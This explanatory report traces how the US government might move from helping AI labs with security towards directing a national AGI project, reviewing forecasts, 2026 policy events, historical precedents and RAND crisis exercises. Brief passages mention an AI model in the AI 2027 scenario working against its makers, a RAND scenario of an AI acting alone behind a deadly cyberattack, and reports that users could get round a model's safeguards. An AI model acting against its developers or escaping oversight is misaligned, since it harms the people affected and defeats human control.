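# How the US government might come to take human-level AI seriously: the stages from security and computing power to a national project

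## What would it mean for the US government to take human-level AI seriously?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No publicly known system could do that in December 2026, but several American companies were trying to build one, and their models were already speeding up AI research. Since 2024, several writers have predicted that the US government will respond in steps, starting by helping the companies guard their models and possibly ending by directing the work itself. By December 2026, it had taken some of those steps. It is still unclear whether the predicted steps form a sequence and whether the last one would make anyone safer.

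### The basic terms

People in the field disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, names AGI in its mission statement, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reports both facts in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), its account of a roundtable it held in the US Capitol in September 2025. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of subjects, with some autonomy.

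Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. It does not exist, and some researchers doubt that it ever will. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so readers cannot tell from the phrase in an official title how capable the systems are.

A trained model is a file of numbers called the model weights. Setting those numbers through training is very expensive, but anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. One speaker at the Capitol roundtable described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by compute, which helps explain why governments care who owns the chips.

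### Why private companies hold the staff, the weights and the chips

A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They employ the people who know how to train them, they hold the weights, and they own or rent the chips.

Money explains much of this. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to spend $895.4 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments are about as much as the US military spends in a year, though Anthropic will pay them over several years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that its founders can largely keep control through a special class of shares.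 A company in that position does not need a federal grant, and outside investors cannot easily pressure it.

The companies also hold most of the information. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. When an outside group closely examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it did so at the company's invitation, and the company could remove any non-public information from the published findings.

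Speakers at the Capitol roundtable said that competition between companies was setting the pace in AI and that governments were responding to it. This is close to the reverse of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb under government command.

### What counts as serious

To count as taking human-level AI seriously, the US government must commit money, technically skilled staff, and legal authority that officials can use even when a company objects, and it must do so because it regards AI as a matter of national security. Hearings and speeches are weaker evidence, because a government can talk about AI a great deal without changing anything.

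The motive in that test is hard to judge. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that Washington was supporting American AI firms for economic reasons, and was not explicitly racing China to AGI. Cheap federal land for a data centre may be ordinary industrial policy, which a government might also offer a car factory. One way to tell a security motive from an economic one is to look at what the government gives up. A ban on selling chips to a rival costs American firms revenue, so it is stronger evidence of a security motive than a subsidy that the same firms lobbied for.

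On security, the roundtable's participants worried that capable models would let people without scientific training make biological weapons, that AI would speed up military research and cyberattacks, and that people might lose control of systems pursuing their own goals. James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the more dramatic claim that AGI will overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that no state could trust an untested system to destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one strike, and he sees more danger in small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. This matters more for predicting what Washington will do, because it means a government could take drastic steps over AGI even if AGI never arrives.

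### The six stages

The predictions differ in detail, but they fit into a rough ladder:

1. Security at AI companies: the government helps firms keep spies and thieves away from their model weights.
2. Support for compute at home: it makes it easier to build data centres, power plants and chip factories in the United States.
3. Chip export controls: it forbids the sale of advanced chips to rival countries without a licence.
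4. A say over which models are released: it tests new models before the public can use them, and may delay or block some of them.
5. Compelled cooperation or part ownership: it orders companies to do certain work or hand over information, or it takes a stake in them.
6. A national project: it directs the building of the most advanced AI, whoever owns the companies.

Security help, support for compute and export controls all leave private companies to choose what to train, how fast to go and when to sell it. A say over releases would give the government part of a decision that used to belong to the company alone. Compulsion and part ownership would give it more control over the business, and under a national project it would also set the goal.

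These stages are a model that events could contradict, and no law or official plan sets them out. The government might skip a stage or go through two at once. It might also stop for good at export controls and testing, which is roughly what the sceptics at the Capitol roundtable would have advised. They thought a centralised state effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might do harm, since AI research is largely open, global and private. A later administration could also undo an earlier one's steps.

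### Who does what in Washington

Two offices in the Commerce Department matter from early on. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. It decides which chips need a licence for sale abroad and whether to grant one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

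On the evidence of 2026, CAISI does poorly on the test of money, staff and authority. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the office as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House link may mean that the president's staff now care about the test results, but it also raises doubts about whether the testers can reach an unwelcome finding.

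Stealing model weights is work for intelligence services, so defending the weights involves the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, so it can see better than any company how foreign intelligence services break in. It is part of the Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025. The department also buys AI and has long used contracts to steer private industry.

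The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, and some of the world's largest supercomputers. It also leads the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Other agencies have joined, including NIST, which announced in August that it would carry out two of its efforts under the mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST 2026). The mission does not put the frontier companies under federal direction, so it is not the national project at the top of the ladder, although the word "national" often goes with its name.

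Congress controls federal spending and writes the laws. Presidents can do a lot with their existing powers, but an office without its own statute is easy to rename, shrink or close. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee vote is an early step towards passing the bill.

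The White House can move fastest. The president can issue executive orders, set priorities for all the departments and settle disputes between them. Since October 2026, the president has also had a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy. However, the next president can cancel anything done by executive order.

### How near human-level AI stood in December 2026

AI had begun to speed up its own development but could not yet do that work alone. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help explained much of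 the gain. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. Forecasters who look at the whole economy give much later dates for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a poll from April and May, the median expert named 2050, assuming that AGI comes before 2100.

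METR's doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", the kind that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Readers must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

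Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's threshold is met if one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. The company may either observe such a doubling or expect one, and in November it relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The decision was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The policy also has a stricter alternative, which is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That would be something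 like human-level AI in a single occupation, and Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to it.

The 2050 date depends heavily on how the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI. Under its definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039.

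Forecasters of this kind have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That is a good reason to give the 2050 date less weight, but not to ignore it, since Todd also finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, while the panel's definition covers every desk job, including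 many where the work can't be checked automatically. The panel's date could therefore be decades too late for AI research and still about right for the last few occupations.

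## Who predicted that the response would come in stages, and what did they expect?

The best-known forecast came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. He expected a US government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. Later forecasters mostly agreed that government control would grow but doubted that it would end in one big project. At least one thought the government was more likely to stay largely uninvolved.

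### Aschenbrenner's forecast

*The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that the government will respond slowly at first and then in a sudden rush. Aschenbrenner bases this on two precedents. In February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. Work on the atomic bomb also began slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the committee that followed did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The full effort started only in December 1941.

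In Aschenbrenner's timetable, AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. Scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, may help persuade them, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading companies. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and people start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project is under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Superintelligence follows by 2030.

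Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the AI companies to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not think the government has to seize the companies. It might instead form a joint venture with them and the firms that own the data centres. The companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

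His main claim is that the project will happen whether or not it is a good idea, which he calls "not normative, but descriptive", and he is not confident that the government will run it well. But the same chapter argues at length that the country needs such a project, so it is hard to separate the prediction from the advocacy. He also has money at stake. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) explains that his fund is known for buying shares in data-centre suppliers, which would presumably do well if Congress spent trillions on data centres.

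The forecast's weak point is that it depends on a shock. Both precedents had one, since hospitals were filling up in March 2020 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. If AI improves quickly but without any single alarming event, they give little reason to expect a rush. Aschenbrenner still expects very fast progress. In an investor letter of 24 November 2026, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, he forecast about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 alone.

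### Soft nationalisation

A forecast of more gradual change, called "soft nationalisation", followed in August 2024. In this forecast, the government gains control over AI companies piece by piece, using whichever powers suit its current concern, while the companies stay privately owned. Full nationalisation would be a last resort.

The model has thirteen sets of policy levers, covering management, operations, security and finance, and each set runs from mild to severe. The government might first require companies to report large training runs, then require a licence for them, and finally ban them. It might start by requiring security clearances for staff and end by putting key researchers on the government payroll, which could amount to conscription. It might also buy a stake of 10 to 25 per cent in a company, take a special share that carries a veto, or buy the whole company. Officials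 combine the levers as threats appear, not in a fixed order, so the model predicts rising control but not which measure comes first.

It gives three reasons why full nationalisation is unlikely:

- American officials tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI, and they would not want to endanger it.
- A takeover would be a legal and financial mess. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI work was tightly bound up with the rest of their business.
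- The government could probably get what it wanted from the milder levers anyway.

Three invented scenarios show how the levers might combine. With low control, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers in 2027 with huge salaries, and the government restricts where key researchers may work and travel. With medium control, intelligence in 2029 suggests that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, so American officials require security clearances, put government representatives on company boards and make firms get permits for advanced chips. With high control, a biotech start-up finds an AI technique in 2035 that makes tailored bioweapons easy to design. The government buys the start-up and bans private research on the technique, but even in this scenario it does not take over the big AI companies.

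Early readers objected that the term "soft nationalisation" is broad enough to include ordinary regulation. Most industries face inspections and reporting rules, and nobody says that the government has nationalised them. The forecasters conceded this for many of the individual measures. This makes the forecast hard to test, because if a single contract or reporting rule counts as soft nationalisation, almost anything the government does will confirm it. A fairer test would count only measures that let officials overrule a company on something important to it.

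### The government's part in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems increasingly do its research for it. The government's part goes like this:

- **Late 2026:** The Defense Department quietly hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research.
- **February 2027:** OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best people. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers talk him out of it. China then steals the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.
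- **May 2027:** The president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. The contract now requires security clearances, and some employees lose their jobs or are sidelined, including people sympathetic to AI safety.
- **August 2027:** The White House tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's staff. It also draws up a plan to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent.
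- **October 2027:** A whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

The government gains nearly all of this control by repeatedly amending the 2026 contract, and it never owns the company. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, with disastrous results. In the other, according to a summary by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, the United States pools its computing power, combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers.

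The forecasters acknowledge that the details are guesses. In a footnote, they write that they are "not at all confident" that a contract of this kind is the most likely route, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. In a follow-up scenario from January 2026, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, there are three leading companies instead of one, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff into all three.

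### Forecasts with less government in them

Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, expected much less in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that the AI Futures Project published in late 2025. The post describes four alternative ways of reaching AGI, rather than stages the country would pass through in turn.

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down and check that the other is keeping its word.
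- **Plan B:** There is no strong agreement, but the US government is fully committed. It builds a lead of at least a year and then spends that lead on making AI safe.
- **Plan C:** Companies lead with little government involvement, and the leading ones worry somewhat about safety.
- **Plan D:** Companies race, the leader is not concerned about safety, and the government has very limited oversight at most.

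Marsh thought C or D most likely and A least likely, because only a handful of people in the federal government understood what the companies were trying to build. That was a judgement about 2025. Governments can learn quickly, and events in 2026 gave this one reasons to do so.

None of these writers gave a careful probability for a government project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports estimates from a 2025 workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such an AI first appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and received the finished model. The average estimate was 34 per cent, with a range of uncertainty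 from 11 to 61 per cent. The most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14 per cent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 per cent. Nationalising a company partway through got 4 per cent, and forcing one to do the work got 3 per cent.

So even people who took the idea seriously thought that a project was less likely than not, and that seizure was very unlikely. The range is wide, so I would not rely heavily on the 34 per cent. The experts said 40 per cent and the forecasters 28, and three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Several participants also commented that an AI that speeds up research may not look dramatic from outside, and that the government could fail to notice in time, which is relevant to Aschenbrenner's missing shock.

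Control might also grow without any visible stages. Officials could visit a leading company and say that their bosses want to follow its progress and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. The laws on exporting military technology are broad enough that the company might not want to argue. If this happens, anyone who counts only statutes and executive orders will underestimate the government's control. The idea is also very hard to test, because this kind of control would not be visible from outside.

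### The Cairo Review's three stages

Some evidence for quiet control appears in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026. It reports that several AI executives believed they were expected to show officials new models early, whether or not any rule required it. The essay also gives the clearest account of stages, with three of them before any seizure:

1. **Visibility:** The government finds out what companies are doing, through reporting rules, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters.
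2. **Conditional permission:** It gets a say over some releases, over who may use the riskiest abilities and over what happens to model weights.
3. **Operational integration:** Companies develop some models in secret for the state, and the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

The first two stages belong to the fourth rung of the ladder described earlier, where the government has a say over which models are released. The third comes close to the fifth rung, compelled cooperation. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all three stages disappoint the government or there is a crisis, and the essay names four events that could push the government further. It expects the industry to end up resembling defence contracting, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. This is close to Aschenbrenner's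 comparison with Boeing, although he expected the companies to pool their work in a single project.

The essay had an advantage over the earlier forecasts because part of what it described had already happened. A June executive order had set up voluntary government access to new models for 30 days before release, and officials had temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Even the third stage had begun in places, since Anthropic's models were running on classified systems. The essay is therefore better evidence of the situation in mid-2026 than of anyone's ability to predict it.

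### How the dated predictions have fared

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 rather than in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the scenario in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

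*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, from April 2026, followed 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Most of the predictions about AI's abilities were running late, but security and government events tended to arrive early, including growing ties between the Defense Department and AI companies. This suggests that Washington wasn't simply reacting to what AI could do. The count is rough, because one person runs the tracker and AI agents gather the evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress partly because the government would intervene, also looked back after a year and found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

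In June, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project "open" because its deadline had not passed. It marked as wrong his prediction that freely downloadable models would fade. The best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading private models. This weakens the case for a government project somewhat, since protecting American secrets is worth less if a rival can soon download a model that is nearly as good.

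News reports from the rest of 2026 bear on the remaining predictions. In June, President Trump suggested that the public might own part of the AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In September, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In November, Stan (2026) described a plan to name more than two dozen firms "national champions" and help them sell abroad (*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*).

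| Forecast | Prediction | Expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Happened, according to the *New Yorker* article that Varun quotes |
| Aschenbrenner | A sombre Washington debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026/27 | Partly: Lichtenberg reports talk of public ownership, but Robles reports a preference for cooperation |
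| Aschenbrenner | A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet: Stan reports support for private champions |
| AI 2027 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | Not by June, when The Cairo Review found Beijing steering private companies |
| AI 2027 | The Defense Department hires the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Early: The Cairo Review describes Anthropic's classified work before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 |
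| AI 2027 | Officials raise nationalisation | February 2027 | A milder version came early: Lichtenberg reports the president raising part ownership in June 2026 |

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both largely failed to predict the government's interest in model releases. In *AI 2027*, officials let OpenBrain sell a cheaper version of its best model in July 2027, even though outside testers have found it extremely dangerous. The real administration was choosing who could use new models a year before that. Soft nationalisation did better, because the measures it listed included licences for particular uses and government control of distribution, but it listed so many possibilities that some were bound to be right.

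### Do such forecasts help to bring about what they predict?

Critics have argued since 2024 that a forecast like Aschenbrenner's also pushes the government toward what it predicts. According to securitisation theory in international relations, measures that would normally be out of the question become acceptable when people with authority persuade others that something threatens the nation's survival. If officials hear that China will race for superintelligence and that America must win, they have a reason to race, and China then has a reason to race too. The critics point to 1946, when a plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because neither superpower would trust the other with its security.

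Kannegieter (2024) argued similarly in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who think the contest will be over in a few years could justify almost anything to win it, including nationalising companies and shutting out foreign researchers. His technical case has aged badly, because he doubted that language models could reason at all and AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. This also weakens his warning, because he was objecting to false urgency, and some urgency is reasonable if AGI really is close.

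The worry that such forecasts could influence events has persisted. The workshop paper warned that overconfident claims about a US project could lead other countries to start their own. In September 2026, Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, had also rejected the comparison between his chips and atomic bombs, though he had a financial interest in selling them. *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", but a forecast can influence people whatever its writers intended.

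The evidence for the objection is fairly weak in Washington's case. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022. In 2023 it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to demand information from AI developers. Both steps came before Aschenbrenner's essay. The Cairo Review connects the steps of 2026 to particular events, such as a model that was very good at finding software flaws and a warning, reportedly from Amazon, that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials would probably have reacted to those events even if nobody had predicted anything. And the national project, which Aschenbrenner thought inevitable, had still not started thirty months after he published. The forecasts may still have shaped how officials understood events, but that would be hard to measure.

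The objection is stronger in Beijing's case. According to the same essay, Chinese analysts already treat Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values override national security. They can also read American predictions of an AGI project. There is no public evidence that such predictions have changed a Chinese decision, but if they led China to launch a crash programme, Washington would have a much better reason to start the project Aschenbrenner described.

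## What moves the government from one stage to the next?

In most of the forecasts, the government neglects AI for years until a shock frightens it, then acts quickly with whatever powers it already has. Aschenbrenner took this pattern from the atomic bomb and Covid, but neither fits it neatly, because officials had started work on both before the events that supposedly prompted them to act. Several AI events shocked Washington in 2026. Officials clearly acted in response to one and probably to another, but the rest are hard to connect with any new policy.

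### Neglect, shock and sudden action

The government neglects human-level AI because preparing for it takes money and political effort now, while the danger is uncertain and few officials can judge it. A shock, such as a model breaking into a company's computers, changes this because people, including the president, can understand it without technical knowledge. The government then has to respond within days or weeks. Congress rarely passes a law that fast, so officials use powers they already have, such as contracts, export rules and emergency orders.

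In *Infinite Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason to expect this. AGI could have very large effects that nobody can predict, so the government probably can't rely mainly on policy made in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises and specific incidents. Drawing on the events of 2026, the Cairo Review similarly suggested that government control may grow less through legislation than through "ad hoc crisis response".

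Something alarming happens in AI almost every month, so nearly any new policy will follow a shock of some kind, whether or not the shock caused it. Better evidence of a causal link would be that officials weren't already preparing the policy, or that they gave the event as their reason.

### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, and the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* give these dates and sums:

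| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 October 1939 | Alexander Sachs, an economist, briefs President Roosevelt on a letter that Einstein wrote in August |
| 21 October 1939 | A new government committee on uranium meets for the first time |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy provide the first money, $6,000 for research at Columbia University |
| June 1940 | With France about to fall, Roosevelt puts the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge of a defence research committee, which takes over the uranium work |
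| May and July 1941 | Two American scientific reviews offer no prospect of a bomb before 1945 |
| July 1941 | A draft British report says that a bomb could be ready in about two years |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to find out whether a bomb is possible and what it would cost |
| 6 November 1941 | A third American review says that a bomb would work and that separating the uranium for it would cost $50–100 million |
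| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| 18 December 1941 | The uranium committee gives the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the November findings |

The government did neglect atomic research at first. Scientists had asked the Army and Navy for money before they went to Roosevelt, and got nothing. In April 1940 the committee was still willing to proceed only on a small scale, a step or two at a time. But the scientists were unsure too. Enrico Fermi, who received the $6,000, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Scientists had not yet reached a consensus, so officials weren't ignoring one by spending very little.

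The turning point came in the summer of 1941, before the United States was at war. According to Gosling, the British report made the difference because it contained specific plans for a bomb that would need about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium and that existing aircraft could carry. Bush and a colleague immediately strengthened the committee and ordered the third review, and Bush went to see Roosevelt without waiting for the result. In *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, the American committee ignores the British findings for months until the full effort begins in December. Both accounts may be accurate, since Bush ranked above the committee, but by Gosling's dates Pearl Harbor explains much less of the move to a full effort.

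The attack still mattered. In October, Roosevelt had authorised only research and kept the decision on production for himself. Bush sent him the third review on 27 November, ten days before the attack, and the country was at war by the time Roosevelt answered. The Department of Energy dates his tentative approval for building the bomb to January 1942. Nobody can know whether he would have approved the bomb in peacetime. By that spring, according to Gosling, the programme had plenty of money and a clear goal but too little time.

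So a credible technical report prompted the government to act, and a shock then removed the limits on funding. If AI follows the same course, the event to watch for is a report that persuades officials that AGI can be built by a rough date and at a given cost. METR's assessment of Anthropic is perhaps the closest so far, but it includes no completion date or cost.

### Covid, January to March 2020

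The federal government had also begun to act before March 2020. Brookings' *The federal government’s coronavirus actions and failures* records that a White House task force began meeting on 27 January. On 31 January, President Trump suspended entry for foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, and the health secretary declared a public health emergency. These steps were tiny compared with what followed. Trump proclaimed a national emergency on 13 March, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal government responses to the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic, 2020*. Two weeks later, 60 days after the task force first met, he signed the largest rescue package in American history, which Congress had passed almost unanimously, as Taylor, Fram and colleagues (2020) reported in *Trump signs $2.2 trillion stimulus after swift congressional votes*.

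The Covid response fits the predicted mechanism better than the atomic bomb does. Officials knew about the danger in January, but the spending came only when everyone could see the damage. They used familiar tools. Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted $2.6 trillion in four relief laws by June 2020, and 86 per cent of it went to six areas, including unemployment insurance, direct payments to households and support for businesses. Existing powers can also have unwanted side effects in an emergency. The January declaration meant that every Covid test needed emergency authorisation from the drug regulator, which added a step when the country needed tests quickly.

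Covid differs from AI in two ways that weaken the comparison. Anyone could follow the daily counts of Covid cases and deaths, and AI progress has no such measure. The Covid laws also mostly gave money away, which is popular. They are decent evidence that Congress might quickly pay for data centres after a scare, but they don't help much in predicting whether it would take control of an industry whose owners objected.

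Emergency powers can also last much longer than the shock. According to Ballotpedia, the COVID-19 national emergency ended on 10 April 2023, more than three years after it began, and 197 members of the House voted against ending it.

### Four possible triggers

The Cairo Review's four triggers for tighter government control are:

1. **A recognised capability threshold:** A model becomes dangerously good at hacking, biology, research without human help or strategic planning. This matters most if the developer itself says that a general release would be unsafe.
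2. **Loss of visibility:** Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in ability or a release, or find that they can't evaluate it independently.
3. **Military dependence:** The armed forces come to rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of an attack. The government then demands guaranteed access and the right to overrule the company.
4. **A geopolitical shock:** China makes a breakthrough, a rival gains computing power through a loophole abroad, or evidence appears that a rival has linked frontier models to its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

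Some of the developments that move the government from one stage to the next draw little attention at first, unlike the attack on Pearl Harbor. The military comes to depend on AI companies contract by contract, and this causes trouble only when a company refuses something. That happened in early 2026, when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials can also lose sight of what AI companies are doing, but this can't alarm anyone until somebody discovers what the officials missed.

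The triggers would probably also lead to different stages. A dangerous model gives officials a reason to control releases, and an unpleasant surprise gives them a reason to make reporting compulsory. Military dependence leads more naturally to compelled cooperation. A Chinese breakthrough could justify a wide range of measures, from tighter export controls to a national project. If that is right, the order of the stages depends partly on which trigger comes first.

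### RAND's Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has had people act out a crisis of this kind to learn how officials might handle one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another RAND report with the same main title, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Exercises in this series last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, many of them acting as members of the president's National Security Council. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.

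In the first round of Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The scenario's 12-month deadline is alarming, but the amount of money is not extraordinary. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone might invest up to $320 billion in AI that year. The players had to decide whether to believe the deadline. They also had to judge whether the American company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

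They often recommended public investment and looser energy rules, which belong to the second stage, support for domestic computing power. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a permanent arrangement for the government and the companies to work together as the technology grew more powerful.

The same news led players to nearly opposite responses, depending on what they already believed about AGI. Some thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They favoured a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures, even though such measures could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

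Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, had a similar result. In four runs, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. According to Smith and colleagues, players who blamed China regarded the attack as an act of war, while players who suspected an AI acting on its own wanted to cooperate quickly with China to contain the AI. Doing both would be very hard. So a shock can make the government hurry, but it doesn't determine which stage comes next.

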